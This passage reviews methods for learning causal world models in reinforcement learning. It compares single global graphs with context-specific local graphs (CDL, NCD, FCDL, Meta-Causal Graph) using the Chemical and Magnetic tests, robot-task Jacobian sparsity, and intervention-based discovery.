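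In practice, the learned graph can also lack real links. If only 1% of the doors were unlocked, the CMI for the push would be 0.01 × 0.53 = 0.005. With a threshold of 0.01, CDL would leave out the link from pushing to doors. CDL also missed links when Wang and colleagues tried it on a simulated robot arm. It found only 61% of the real links, though about 98% of the links it included were real. Among those it missed were links to the arm from two blocks that could obstruct it, because the arm seldom touched them. These figures are somewhat inflated, since the experimenters chose the threshold that best matched the true graph.

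GRADER had the same difficulty when it learned only from random behaviour. Its score in the key-and-door test was then 13.9 instead of 61.4, because a random agent rarely arrives at the door with the key. (The predictor lacked those experiences too, so the graph may not account for the whole loss.)

Ding and colleagues knew about local causal graphs but chose a single graph for all contexts. They argue that a single graph can also handle local influences, because an arrow only allows one variable to affect another, and the equation behind the arrow determines the size of the effect. In the door example, a neural network would only have to learn the single fixed rule described earlier. Wang and colleagues add that when a model chooses a variable's parents according to the current state, an unfamiliar value can make it choose the wrong ones. But they acknowledge that an object depends on the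 robot's hand only while the hand is holding it, and that a local graph could leave out the link the rest of the time.

### The Chemical test

In 2024, Hwang and colleagues used two small simulated worlds to test whether a single graph is enough. The first, Chemical, is a variant of the world of coloured objects. It has ten nodes, each in one of five colours, and the agent's task is to give every node a target colour. An action sets one node's colour, and the nodes downstream then change with probabilities that depend on their parents' colours. Normally the graph is "full", meaning each node influences all the later ones, so the last node has nine parents. When the first node, the root, is red, most of these links switch off. In the full-fork version, only the links from the root remain, while in full-chain, each node depends only on the one before it.

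During training, the model receives the correct colours of all ten nodes, in both contexts. The rules of the world stay the same in the test, but the experimenters set the root to red and corrupt two, four or six of the other nodes. Each colour is normally encoded as five numbers, a single 1 and four 0s. The experimenters multiply a corrupted node's numbers by random noise with a standard deviation of 100, so the 1 might become 80 or −130. Only the clean nodes count towards the score, and while the root is red, the corrupted colours are irrelevant to predicting them. The root stays clean, so the model has the information it needs to recognise the context.

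The table shows how often each model predicted a clean node's next colour correctly. Guessing would give about 20%.

| Model | Full-fork, none corrupted | Full-fork, two corrupted | Full-chain, none corrupted | Full-chain, two corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense network | 88.3% | 31.1% | 84.4% | 28.7% |
| CDL | 89.2% | 35.6% | 86.9% | 34.9% |
| GRADER | 87.8% | 37.9% | 84.2% | 36.8% |
| Model given the true global graph | 89.6% | 33.9% | 85.8% | 34.6% |

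All four models did well under training conditions, so Ding and colleagues were right that a network can learn the switching rule from data. The learned rule failed when irrelevant inputs took unfamiliar values. Mistakes in the learned graph don't explain CDL's failure, because the model with the true global graph did no better.

Zhao and colleagues report the same accuracies for these models to two decimal places, so their table is not an independent replication. The noise is also far more extreme than most real sensor errors, and a check for inputs outside the training range would catch much of it. The test shows that these models depend on inputs they should ignore, but not how often this would matter in practice.

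### Why the true global graph fails

The true global graph has arrows from the corrupted nodes to later clean ones, because those links are active whenever the root isn't red. The corrupted values therefore enter the network that predicts the clean nodes, and the network has to cancel their influence without help from the graph.

A network that uses one graph for all contexts learns to switch off a link only approximately. In the equation Y = R · g(X) + noise, R is 0 when the link is off. Suppose a trained network has learned 0.01 instead, and g(X) = X. While X is 0 or 1, the error is at most 0.01, so training does little to correct it. If X becomes 100, the error is 1, which is as large as the effect of changing X from 0 to 1 when the link is on. A real network is more complicated, but it has the same problem because the training data contain no inputs of that size. If the graph for this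 context has no arrow from X to Y, the model doesn't use X to compute Y, so X causes no error at any size.

The results for larger numbers of corrupted nodes fit this explanation. With the true global graph in full-fork, accuracy on the clean nodes rose from 33.9% with two corrupted nodes to 36.5% with four and 42.5% with six. The root probably accounts for this rise. It has no parents among the other nodes, so even the global graph shields it from corruption, and its share of the clean nodes grows from one in eight to one in six to one in four. If the model always predicted the root correctly, its accuracy on the other clean nodes would be about 24%, 24% and 23%, only slightly better than guessing. The global graph would then have protected hardly any nodes besides the root.

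### From prediction to planning

Hwang and colleagues also let an agent plan with each model. In Chemical, the agent has at most 25 steps and earns up to 1 point at each, depending on the share of clean nodes that have their target colour.

The second world, Magnetic, has a robot arm, a moving ball and a box on a table. The ball and the box are each either red or black. The box attracts the ball if both are red and otherwise has no effect on it. Colours and starting positions vary at random between episodes, so the training data include both contexts. The arm has to reach the ball, which requires predicting where the ball will go. The agent earns up to 1 point per step when the arm is close to the ball.

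In the test, at least one of the two objects is black, so the box does not affect the ball. The experimenters place the box at a position that never occurred in training, drawing its coordinates with a standard deviation of 100. The table measures 0.9 by 0.6, so the box is usually far off it. Six arrows of the global graph are inactive in this context, but a model that uses the global graph still takes the box's position as an input when it predicts the ball.

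| Model | Chemical (full-fork), training conditions | Chemical (full-fork), two corrupted | Magnetic, training conditions | Magnetic, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense network | 19.00 | 6.49 | 8.37 | 0.86 |
| CDL | 18.95 | 9.37 | 8.75 | 1.10 |
| GRADER | 18.65 | 9.27 | – | – |
| Model given the true global graph | 19.64 | 7.83 | 8.42 | 0.95 |

GRADER has no Magnetic results because its independence tests took about 30 minutes each there. In Chemical, a single graph preserved slightly more reward than a dense network did. In Magnetic, the test rewards of the three models differ by less than the typical variation between runs, so the global graph brought no clear benefit. Zhao and colleagues report a Magnetic reward of 2.10 for the dense network instead of 0.86, which suggests that the absolute values depend on details of the set-up. In Hwang and colleagues' experiments, their own model,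 which learns a separate graph for each context, earned far more reward than any of these models in both tests.

A single graph causes similar trouble when some inputs are irrelevant to the task rather than to the context. In *Building Minimal and Reusable Causal State Abstractions for Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a simulated arm stacked one block on another while other movable blocks lay nearby. CDL keeps every movable block in its model because the arm could move any of them. When the experimenters replaced the variables that didn't matter for the task with noise, the agent that used the variables CDL selected did worse. An agent that kept only the variables relevant to the task performed about as well as before.

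## Learning a separate causal graph for each context

If a push affects a door only when the door is unlocked, a model could use one graph for unlocked doors and another for locked ones. This idea is older than learned world models. Boutilier, Friedman and colleagues (2013), in *Context-Specific Independence in Bayesian Networks*, a paper that first appeared in 1996, define X and Y as independent in the context c if

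P(X | Y, c) = P(X | c).

Context-specific independence means that Y adds no information about X once we know that the context has one particular value, c. Ordinary conditional independence requires this for every value of the context variable.

### Labels on the arrows

For a closed door, the chance of opening depends on the push and the lock as follows:

| | Unlocked | Locked |
|---|---|---|
| Push | 0.9 | 0 |
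| No push | 0 | 0 |

Both entries for locked doors are 0, so pushing makes no difference when the door is locked. Boutilier and colleagues call the arrow from push to door "vacuous" in that context, and they delete all vacuous arrows to get the context's graph. The two entries without a push are also equal, so the lock makes no difference when nobody pushes.

They store such tables as decision trees. A tree that tests the lock first stops there if the door is locked and tests the push only if the door is unlocked. This shows that the push is irrelevant at locked doors. But every path through the tree includes the lock test, so the tree doesn't show that the lock is irrelevant without a push. A tree that tests the push first has the opposite problem.

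Pensar, Nyman and colleagues (2013), in *Labeled Directed Acyclic Graphs*, label the arrows of a graph to show when each has no effect. A label lists the values of the other parents for which the arrow has no effect. If a door opens only when it is unlocked and someone pushes it, the arrow from push to door gets the label "locked", and the arrow from lock to door gets "no push". Anyone who knows the context can use the labels to find its local graph, so one labelled graph can replace a collection of separate graphs.

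In one example, a guard watches workers, visitors and spies approach a building. Spies always wear a badge and visitors never do, but among workers, women wear one more often than men. The arrow from gender to badge is therefore labelled "spy, visitor", the two contexts in which gender doesn't affect badge-wearing. An ordinary graph needs 11 probabilities here, and the labelled graph needs 9.

Labels of this kind work for variables with a few possible values. They work less well for continuous variables, such as the force of a push on a heavy door and its distance from the hinge. The door opens only if force multiplied by distance is large enough. At most distances a light push does nothing and a strong one opens the door, so a list of distances cannot specify when the force matters. The context is a region of combinations of force and distance. *On Discovery of Local Independence over Continuous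 Variables via Neural Contextual Decomposition* (Hwang, Kwak and colleagues, 2023) extends the definition to such regions. An input is irrelevant in a region if changing it without leaving the region never changes the probabilities of the outcome.

### Recombining recorded experience

Pitis and colleagues used local causal graphs to create additional training data. Suppose their two-armed robot raises its left arm in one recorded transition and turns its right arm in another. If the arms were far apart both times, neither affected the other. The researchers can then combine the left arm's movement from the first transition with the right arm's movement from the second to create a transition that could have happened but was not recorded.

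Counterfactual Data Augmentation (CoDA) works out the local graph of each record and looks for parts that have no links between them. It swaps one such part with the matching part of another record, then works out the local graph of the result. If the swapped part is no longer separate, for example because the arms would now touch, CoDA discards the new transition. With n records of m separate parts each, there are up to n^m combinations, so 1,000 records of two separate arms could give a million transitions.

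The separate parts must also follow the same equations in both records. Pitis and colleagues illustrate this with two rooms, one with an icy floor. Within each room the floor never changes, so a local graph has no arrow from the floor to the robot's movement. If CoDA combined a slide across the ice with the floor of the other room, it would produce a transition that can't happen. Comparing the two local graphs wouldn't reveal the error, because the graphs are the same and only the strength of the effect differs.

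In a version of the game Pong, an agent that learned from 25,000 recorded steps had an average success score of 13.2. Adding an equal number of steps recombined by CoDA raised the score to 43.8, while adding steps generated by a learned world model raised it only to 18.5. With 250,000 recorded steps, CoDA raised the score less, from 78.2 to 85.0.

Pitis and colleagues also tested a neural network on colliding objects. The network helped the agent when it only determined which objects affected each other, but did badly when it generated the new data itself. Deciding whether two objects interact seems to have been easier than predicting the result. The agent learned faster still with the true local graphs, so the network's graphs must have contained errors that slowed learning.

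### A new graph for every sample

The network in these experiments was a transformer, which assigns an attention weight to each input when it computes an output. Pitis and colleagues took a low weight to mean that there was no causal link. *SPARTAN* (Lei, Schölkopf and Posner, 2024) explains why this is unreliable. A transformer can predict well as long as the weight on the true cause isn't zero, and nothing in its training makes that weight larger than the others. A threshold on the weights can therefore keep false links and drop real ones.

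Neural Contextual Decomposition (NCD), which Hwang and colleagues proposed in 2023, removes inputs completely. One network takes all the inputs and estimates the probability that each is relevant. NCD uses these probabilities to draw a mask of ones and zeros, then sets an input to 0 wherever the mask is 0. A second network predicts the outcome from the masked inputs and the mask, which distinguishes a removed input from one whose value happens to be 0. The two networks train together to maximize the probability of the recorded outcomes.

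Hwang and colleagues compared NCD with the attention method by the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a method rates a randomly chosen active link above a randomly chosen inactive one. Guessing gives 0.5. In synthetic data with nine inputs, where a different three mattered in each region, NCD scored 0.96 to 0.98 and the attention method about 0.50. NCD's scores fell to 0.82 to 0.88 when the groups of relevant inputs differed in size. With three to five colliding objects, NCD scored 0.87 to 0.94 and the attention method 0.69 to 0.72.

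NCD computes a new mask for every sample. With ten inputs, each predicted variable has 1,024 possible masks, and training doesn't force two samples from the same context to have the same mask. The network that computes the mask also receives the irrelevant inputs, so an unusual value in one of them can change the graph.

This happened in the Magnetic test, where a box attracts a ball only if both are red. In 2024, Hwang and colleagues examined NCD's graphs for the non-magnetic context and found that they included three of the six inactive links, even when the box was in a familiar position. When the box was in an unfamiliar position, the graphs were entirely wrong, although the context was the same.

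More than one graph may also fit a context equally well. Suppose a door is stiff when two warning lamps are both bright and swings freely when both are dim. Among these moments, either lamp alone predicts how the door moves, so a graph with an arrow from the first lamp fits as well as one with an arrow from the second. Hwang and colleagues (2023) prove that this can't happen in a convex region, one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. The moments in this example form two separate clusters, so the proof doesn't apply.

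### How FCDL works

Fine-Grained Causal Dynamics Learning (FCDL), the 2024 method, allows only a fixed number K of graphs and assigns every sample to one of them. It makes a prediction in five steps:

1. **Encode.** A neural network, the encoder, turns the current state and action into a short list of numbers, h.
2. **Choose a code.** FCDL stores K codes, which are lists of the same length as h. It replaces h with the nearest code, e. All the samples that share a code form a group.
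3. **Decode.** Another network turns e into a probability for each possible link, and FCDL draws a graph A from these probabilities. An entry of 1 in A means that the link is active, and 0 means that it isn't.
4. **Mask.** For each variable to be predicted, FCDL removes every input whose entry in A is 0.
5. **Predict.** A network for that variable predicts its next value from the remaining inputs and the number of the code.

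If K is 1, all contexts share one graph, as in CDL. If there are no codes and the decoder works directly on h, every sample gets its own graph, as in NCD. Hwang and colleagues use K = 16 in their main experiments.

Nobody tells FCDL what the contexts are or which links are active in them. It learns the encoder, codes, graphs and predictors together by minimising one loss:

L = −log P(s′ | s, a; A) + λ‖A‖₁ + ‖sg[h] − e‖² + β‖h − sg[e]‖²

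Here s is the state, a the action and s′ the next state. The symbol sg, for "stop gradient", means that training treats the quantity in brackets as fixed.

| Term | What it does |
|---|---|
| −log P(s′ \| s, a; A) | Penalises predictions that gave the recorded next state a low probability |
| λ‖A‖₁ | Adds λ for every active link in the graph |
| ‖sg[h] − e‖² | Moves the chosen code towards the encoder's output |
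| β‖h − sg[e]‖² | Keeps the encoder's output close to the chosen code |

Hwang and colleagues set λ to 0.001 and β to 0.25 in their experiments. In practice, they update the codes with a moving average of the encoder's outputs, which serves the same purpose as the third term.

Training a neural network requires knowing how a small change in each part would alter the loss. A small change in h usually leaves the nearest code the same, so the loss doesn't change. FCDL therefore calculates how a change in the code e would affect the loss and applies the same correction to h. If a sample is in the wrong group, its graph lacks a link that it needs, and the prediction error is large. The correction to h is then large as well, which makes the sample more likely to move to another group next time.

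### Why a penalty on links separates the contexts

Suppose the state includes the lock and a lamp, and a push can have any force. If a door is unlocked, a stronger push is more likely to open it. As before, 80% of the doors are unlocked.

If all samples are in one group, the door needs two incoming arrows, from the force and the lock. If FCDL uses two groups and splits the samples by the lamp, both groups still contain locked and unlocked doors, so both graphs need both arrows. If it splits them by the lock, the locked group needs no arrows because nothing opens those doors. The unlocked group needs only the arrow from the force because the lock never varies within the group. The average number of arrows is then 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8, compared with 2 for the other two arrangements. All three can predict equally well, so the penalty on links favours the split by the lock.

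The penalty has to be small, or FCDL would delete links it needs. In the previous section's yes-or-no push example, deleting the arrow from push to door raises the average prediction loss by 0.42, the CMI calculated there. It lowers the penalty by only 0.001, so FCDL keeps the arrow.

### What the theorems guarantee

Hwang and colleagues prove two theorems about the best possible value of the first two terms of the loss. The first is that, for any division of the samples into groups, the best-scoring graphs are the true local graphs of those groups, provided λ is small enough. This holds even for a useless division such as the one by the lamp, where both local graphs have every edge of the global graph.

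According to the second theorem, if FCDL also chooses the best division and K is at least the number of contexts, then no group mixes two true contexts, though one context may be split across several groups. If K is smaller, the best division still has the lowest average number of links possible with K groups.

These guarantees rest on several assumptions:

- The agent observes the full state, already split into variables, and links run only from one moment to the next.
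- There are no hidden confounders.
- The data reveal every real dependence, with no exact cancellations and no ambiguity like that of the two lamps.
- The networks can represent the true probabilities, and training finds the best solution. The theorems describe the true distribution, which corresponds to unlimited data.

The first assumption restricts FCDL to the easiest kind of hidden context, one that is visible in the current state but unlabelled. If the bolt is inside the door, a locked and an unlocked door give the encoder the same input, so they get the same code and the same graph, whatever the value of K. FCDL would also have trouble with the caretaker's logs, which contain no pushes at locked doors.

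The second theorem also requires that no part of a context have a different graph from the whole. Discrete variables can violate this condition. If a push is a yes-or-no variable, it doesn't vary among the pushes at unlocked doors, so that group needs no arrow from push to door. In all other cases the door stays closed, so they can form a second group that needs no arrows into the door either. This division therefore scores better than the split by the lock. The variables in the Chemical test, colours and actions, are all discrete, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply there, and the support for FCDL in that test comes from the experiment.

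### Results in Chemical and Magnetic

The table gives the scores that Hwang and colleagues originally published for the Chemical and Magnetic tests, averaged over eight runs.

| Test | CDL (one graph) | NCD (a graph per sample) | FCDL (K = 16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, full-fork, none corrupted | 89.2% | 90.1% | 89.5% |
| Accuracy, full-fork, two corrupted | 35.6% | 41.6% | 66.4% |
| Accuracy, full-fork, four corrupted | 35.8% | 37.5% | 58.5% |
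| Accuracy, full-fork, six corrupted | 42.2% | 42.3% | 49.1% |
| Accuracy, full-chain, two corrupted | 34.9% | 40.0% | 60.3% |
| Reward, full-fork, two corrupted | 9.37 | 10.95 | 15.27 |
| Reward, Magnetic, training conditions | 8.75 | 8.48 | 8.52 |
| Reward, Magnetic, test | 1.10 | 1.31 | 4.81 |

The three methods perform about equally under training conditions. When irrelevant inputs take unfamiliar values, FCDL does much better than the others, but its performance still drops considerably, with its Magnetic reward falling from about 8.5 to 4.81. Its results also vary widely between runs (66.4% ± 12.2 percentage points and 4.81 ± 3.01), so a single training run could easily produce a model that is far less robust than the average suggests.

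With the correct local graph, accuracy would stay near 89%. One likely reason for the drop is that the masks protect only the predictors. The encoder still reads every input, including the corrupted ones, so a large enough error can push h towards the wrong code and make FCDL use the wrong graph. Consistent with this, accuracy falls from 66.4% to 49.1% as the number of corrupted nodes rises from two to six. If we also assume that FCDL always predicted the root correctly, its accuracy on the other clean nodes was about 62% with two corrupted nodes and 32% with six.

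Hwang and colleagues examined the groups in runs with K = 4. In one run on full-fork, all the training samples from the fork context shared a single code, and the graph for that code closely matched the true one. Most of the corrupted test samples also got this code. In another run, two codes covered the fork context, which the theorem allows. With K = 16 in Magnetic, FCDL found separate groups for a black ball and for a black box, either of which turns the magnetic force off.

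Full-fork has two contexts, so K = 2 should be enough in theory, but training with K = 2 was often unstable. Samples kept switching between the two codes, and in failed runs both codes ended up with the global graph. The theorem describes the best solution, but training doesn't always find it. The average reward with two corrupted nodes was 13.44 ± 5.41 for K = 2, compared with 14.95 ± 1.16 for K = 8 and 16.12 ± 1.43 for K = 32. Larger values of K use little extra memory, so a user doesn't need to know the exact number of contexts.

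FCDL also cannot report that a context is new. It assigns every sample to the nearest of its K codes, so a door that works differently from every door in the training data gets the graph of some familiar kind of door.

### Other ways to learn local graphs

Zhao and colleagues use FCDL's codes to learn their Meta-Causal Graph, and they add an agent that chooses its own interventions. Other recent methods do not use a fixed set of codes.

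SPARTAN is a transformer that computes a new graph at every time step, like NCD, but it draws each connection as fully on or fully off. A transformer has several layers, so information can still get from one object to another through a third. SPARTAN therefore counts all the paths between two objects and penalises their total number. Lei and colleagues found that a fixed penalty weight λ was hard to set, because too high a value removed every connection. So they measure the prediction error of a fully connected model, and SPARTAN removes connections only while its own error is no higher than that. This avoids choosing λ by hand, but it doesn't ensure that two moments in the same context get the same graph.

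Rabel and Runge use statistical tests instead of neural networks. Sorting whole samples into contexts is difficult if only one link changes, because the unaffected variables add noise. Their method examines a few variables at a time and tests whether the link between two of them is always present, always absent or present only some of the time. Replacing one large problem with many small tests raises the risk that some give a wrong answer by chance. In *Causal Process Models*, Orujlu, Gumbsch and colleagues (2025) treat the discovery of changing graphs as a reinforcement learning problem.

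Local graphs can guide exploration and skill learning as well as prediction. *Causality-Inspired Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, 2026) describes ELDEN, an agent that earns a bonus for causing interactions its model is uncertain about, such as touching an object for the first time. A related method, SkiLD, rewards an agent for learning skills that produce particular interactions. Wang says it is still an open problem how an agent could recognise familiar types of object in a new environment and reuse what it has learned about their causal links.

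### How sparse robot dynamics are

Separate graphs are worthwhile only if the local graphs have clearly fewer links than the global one, which varies between systems. *Disentangling Dynamical Systems* (2026) reports that in a simulation of bouncing objects, the learned global graph contained every possible link, because any two objects can collide at some point. But for a system of springs, the global graph was sparse enough to separate the system's underlying parameters, which was the paper's goal.

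Researchers have tested most methods for learning local graphs mainly in worlds whose designers knew the graph. In *Dynamic Sparsity*, Pandaram, Hollenstein and colleagues (2025) measured the links in eight standard simulated robot tasks, including running, swimming and spinning an object with a finger. The simulator can calculate how much a tiny change in each variable would alter every variable at the next step. The table of these numbers is called a Jacobian, and a zero in it means that the tiny change has no effect. They collected a million steps per task from trained agents and counted the entries that were always zero.

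| Task | Entries between state variables that were always zero |
|---|---|
| Ball in cup, cart and pole, two finger tasks | 0% |
| Running cheetah, running walker | 5.25% |
| Swimmer | 11.72% |
| Reaching arm | 18.75% |

Every part of the action affected every state variable at some point in all eight tasks. A global graph would therefore remove few or no inputs, which limits the benefit of methods like CDL in tasks of this kind. However, Pandaram and colleagues count an entry as zero only if it is below 10⁻¹², so a link counts as present even if its effect is far too small to matter for planning.

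Many more entries were zero some of the time, often depending on contact. The finger affects the object only while touching it, and the cup affects the ball only while the string is taut or the ball is inside. In most tasks, the share of zeros took only a few values and stayed the same for several steps at a time. This suits methods like FCDL, which assume a limited number of contexts. But a zero in the Jacobian means only that tiny changes have no effect. If a light push doesn't move a heavy door, a slightly stronger one won't either, but a much stronger one will. A local graph based on the Jacobian would have no arrow from push to door and could mislead an agent deciding how hard to push.

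Pandaram and colleagues also trained ordinary neural networks to predict the next state. The networks' Jacobians contained far fewer zeros than the true Jacobians, even when training included the true Jacobian as an additional target. A general penalty on the Jacobian's entries produced more zeros but made the predictions worse.

Training with the true Jacobian taught the networks more of the true structure but barely changed their accuracy on held-out data. The held-out data came from the same agents as the training data, so the experiment didn't test predictions in unfamiliar states, where FCDL had its advantage in Chemical and Magnetic.

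## Finding the contexts by intervening

FCDL learns from whatever transitions the agent happens to collect. But an agent that can act can collect data about locked doors deliberately, by going to one and pushing it.

### What watching leaves undecided

Observation alone often can't show which way a causal arrow points. If a corridor is cold whenever its door is open, the open door may be cooling the corridor, or the cold may be shrinking the latch and letting the door spring open. According to *MetaCaDI* (2025), a paper on causal discovery across several environments, observational data narrow a graph down only to its Markov equivalence class (the set of graphs that imply the same conditional independences), unless the researcher also assumes something about the form of the equations. Intervening on a variable can settle the direction, because it changes only what lies downstream. If somebody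 opens the door and the corridor cools, the arrow runs from door to corridor.

Time order usually fixes the direction of a causal link in a world model, but it doesn't show whether the link exists. *Towards Intervention-Centric Causal Reasoning in Learning Agents* (Lansdell, 2020) gives an example with three variables, which could be a switch, a lamp and a bell. The lamp comes on one step after the switch, and the bell rings one step after the lamp. Either the lamp sets off the bell, or the switch sets off both with different delays. If the lamp never comes on by itself, both arrangements produce the same observations. A neural network that had to identify the right arrangement after ten observations could not learn to do so just by watching. It learned within a few thousand trials when it received a signal marking each outside intervention, or when it could intervene itself.

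Hidden contexts make causal links harder to find. *Interventional Causal Discovery in a Mixture of DAGs* (Varici, Katz and colleagues, 2024) studies data that come from several causal graphs, with no record of which graph produced which sample. (A DAG is a causal graph without loops.) Passive data from a single graph with no hidden variables at least show which pairs of variables are linked, but passive data from several graphs don't show even that. Suppose a door is open 90% of the time by day and 10% by night, while a lamp is on 10% of the time by day and 90% by night. Neither ever affects the other. If half of the records come from each period, the lamp is on in 18% of the records with an open door and in 82% of those with a closed one. Varici and colleagues call a pair of variables "emergent" if no context has a link between them but they depend on each other in the pooled data, whichever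 other recorded variables are held constant.

Opening the door by hand exposes the false link, because the lamp doesn't respond. Setting one variable at a time is enough for a single graph, but multiple contexts generally require setting several at once. To find out whether X is a parent of Y in any context, an agent may have to simultaneously set one more variable than Y has parents across all contexts. Setting Y's other parents blocks the indirect routes from X to Y. Varici and colleagues' algorithm finds every link among n variables with at most 2n² − n interventions, or 190 for ten variables.

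Even a complete list of links may not reveal the contexts. Suppose a button can open a door and light a lamp. In one building it sometimes does both and sometimes neither, while in another it always does exactly one. The list of links is the same for both buildings. Varici and colleagues point out that, without further assumptions, tests of conditional independence can't distinguish such cases, even after every possible intervention. In this example, if we knew that the door and lamp respond reliably when their links are active, a few presses would show whether they respond together.

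Rabel and Runge describe two more limits on finding contexts in passive data. First, a context has to last for a while. Their method cuts the record into blocks of neighbouring observations and measures a link's strength in each block, which works only if most blocks fall within a single context. If the lock changed at every step, all the blocks would show the same mixture of contexts. Second, they prove that no test with a guaranteed error rate can use a finite sample to distinguish a link that vanishes in one context from a link that only becomes very weak there. A door that never opens and a door that opens for one push in a million will almost always give the same results in a thousand pushes. An agent that chooses its own pushes faces the same limit, though such a small difference rarely matters to a plan.

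### Rewarding an agent for refuting its model

In *Resolving Spurious Correlations in Causal Models of Environments via Interventions*, Volodin, Wichers and Nixon (2020) made an early attempt to have an agent design its own interventions. They compare the task to predicting the sunrise. Someone who has always lived near a rooster may rely on its crowing, and has to move out of earshot to find that the sun rises anyway.

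In their grid world, an agent eats food to stay alive and earns reward by opening chests with keys. In two of the three layouts, it usually picks up a key before it reaches the food. The food reading is noisy and sometimes shows food where there is none. A model fitted to this behaviour predicts health better from the food reading combined with whether the agent holds a key than from the food reading alone, so its graph gets a false arrow from keys to health. To remove the arrow, the agent has to use up the key on a chest and then eat.

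The method works in rounds. It fits a graph to all the data so far, by linear regression of each variable on every variable one step earlier, and drops the small weights. It then constructs a reward for behaviour that could refute the graph, trains the agent on that reward, and adds the agent's new experience to the data. Volodin and colleagues compared three such rewards:

- **Loss** pays the agent for the model's squared prediction error.
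- **Edge** picks one arrow, such as the one from keys to health, and pays the agent for having many keys and low health.
- **Node** picks one variable and pays the agent for bringing it to a chosen value while changing as little else as possible.

Random actions recovered the true graph in the layout with randomly placed items. In the other two layouts, random actions and an agent trained on the ordinary reward almost never recovered it, while agents with an intervention reward succeeded more often. Of the intervention rewards, Loss worked best. Edge and Node depend on picking the right target and stopped producing useful behaviour in more complex environments. The experiments were small, with ten runs per setting, and used variables the researchers designed by hand.

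Volodin and colleagues also worked out when random actions are enough. If some graph predicts the visible variables perfectly, random actions will eventually reveal it, because they will eventually include any useful sequence of actions. This can take a long time. If reaching a state requires ten correct choices in a row between two actions, a random agent gets there about once in a thousand attempts. If the visible variables don't determine what happens next, two policies can lead to different best-fitting graphs, however much data each produces. Volodin and colleagues therefore define the true graph as the one with the smallest prediction error under its worst-case policy, which still gives a single graph for all contexts.

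### The Meta-Causal Graph

Zhao and colleagues combine interventions with a separate graph for each context. Their Meta-Causal Graph has two parts:

- A set of causal graphs, one for each context u. A table M_u describes each graph. Its entry M_u[i, j] is 1 if variable i is a parent of variable j in that context and 0 otherwise.
- A map C that assigns every observed state x to a context, u = C(x).

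Any two contexts must have different tables. In the door example, C depends on the lock. The entry from push to door is 1 in the table for unlocked doors and 0 in the table for locked doors. To predict the door's next position, the model looks up the context and uses only the parents listed in that context's table.

The agent has to learn both parts. Zhao and colleagues take over FCDL's set of codes for this, with one difference: FCDL's encoder also reads the action, whereas C depends on the state alone. Training repeats four steps:

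1. Find the code for the current state and draw a graph from its link probabilities M̂[i, j], as in FCDL.
2. Choose the intervention do(X_i = x′) with the highest curiosity reward and carry it out.
3. Compare the result with what the model expected without the intervention, and adjust the link probabilities.
4. Train the predictor on the new transition, with a penalty on links as in FCDL, and update the codes.

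Only the second and third steps are new. With FCDL, the agent never acts in order to check a link.

### Testing a link

To test whether X_i influences X_j, the agent sets X_i to a new value and calculates

Δ_ij = log P(next X_j | state, do(X_i = x′)) − log P(next X_j | state).

Suppose the robot is at an unlocked door and, without intervention, pushes half of the time. The model then gives the door a 0.45 chance of opening when the robot's action is unobserved, and a 0.9 chance under do(push). If the door opens, Δ = log(0.9 / 0.45) = 0.69. If the door sticks, Δ = log(0.1 / 0.55) = −1.70. The training loss raises M̂[i, j] when Δ is positive and lowers it when Δ is negative.

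Averaged over many pushes, Δ is 0.9 × 0.69 − 0.1 × 1.70 = 0.45. If the model's probabilities are correct, this average cannot be negative, and it is zero only if the intervention makes no difference, so it would be a sound test. As printed, however, the formula refers to a single outcome, and the loss uses only the sign of Δ. This works for an ordinary unlocked door, because nine pushes in ten favour the link. But if a stiff door opens for only one push in ten, each failed push gives Δ = log(0.9 / 0.95) = −0.05, so nine results in ten count against a real link. If positive and negative results have equal weight, this loss would remove the link. At a locked door Δ is exactly 0, so the test has no effect and the penalty on links has to remove the link.

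### The curiosity reward

The reward for an intervention is the model's total uncertainty about the graph of the current context:

R(do(X_i = x′)) = sum over all pairs (i, j) of H(M̂_C(X)[i, j]).

H is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty. It is 0 when a link's probability is 0 or 1 and highest, at 1 bit, when the probability is 0.5. A context with two possible links has a total entropy of 0.16 bits if their probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01, and 2 bits if both are 0.5. A robot that knows how unlocked doors behave but is unsure about locked ones therefore gets more reward at a locked door.

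The sum covers all pairs of variables, regardless of which variable the agent sets and to what value. As printed, an intervention therefore affects the reward only through the context it leads to. A robot already at a locked door earns the same reward for pushing the door as for switching on a nearby lamp, although only the push tests the uncertain link. The Edge reward of Volodin and colleagues targets a specific link, but that link has to be the right one.

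Entropy also measures only the model's uncertainty, which can be low even when the model is wrong. Like FCDL, this model treats a new kind of lock as a familiar one, and it may have little uncertainty about the familiar lock's graph. The reward is then close to zero where the robot would learn most from a trial. The Loss reward would rise when predictions fail, but it would also rise for random outcomes, such as a door that sometimes sticks.

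### Why a penalty on links keeps contexts apart

Zhao and colleagues prove two theorems about the best solution. If the number of codes equals the number of contexts, the learned map C matches the true one, except that the contexts may be labeled differently. If there are more codes than contexts, several codes may cover the same context, but no code covers more than one context.

The proofs assume that a graph learned from pooled data is the global graph of the contexts in that data. Merging two contexts then gives a graph with every link from either one, and the penalty makes this worse than keeping the contexts separate.

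In their proof, Zhao and colleagues claim that the merged graph has more links than either of the originals. This is false for the door. The unlocked graph has one link, from push to door, the locked graph has none, and the merged graph has one. The claim fails whenever one context's graph contains the other's, as in both test worlds. In Chemical, the full graph has 45 links between nodes, including the 9 links of the fork. In Magnetic, every link that is active in the non-magnetic context is also active in the magnetic one.

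The conclusion still holds, because the penalty depends on the average number of links per sample. If 80% of the doors are unlocked, separate graphs have an average of 0.8 links, and the merged graph has 1. In general, if two contexts make up shares p₁ and p₂ of the samples, merging them raises the average by

p₁ × (number of links found only in context 2) + p₂ × (number of links found only in context 1).

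This is positive whenever the two graphs differ and both contexts occur. For example, if the root in full-fork is red a fifth of the time, merging adds 0.2 × 36 = 7.2 links per sample. Hwang and colleagues state their result for FCDL in terms of this average, so it does not have the same gap.

The formula also shows why a model can easily miss a rare context. If one door in a thousand is locked, merging the locked and unlocked contexts adds only 0.001 links per sample on average. With FCDL's penalty of 0.001 per link, the loss rises by 0.000001. The best possible solution still separates the two contexts, but training is unlikely to respond to such a small difference.

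### Is the pooled graph really the union?

The assumption about pooled data is not exactly right, even in the door example. If the lock is one of the variables, the pooled graph needs an arrow from the lock that neither local graph needs, so it has two links while the union has only one. If the recorded variables don't reveal the context, emergent pairs also give the pooled graph links that appear in no context. In both cases merging adds more links than the assumption implies, which strengthens the argument.

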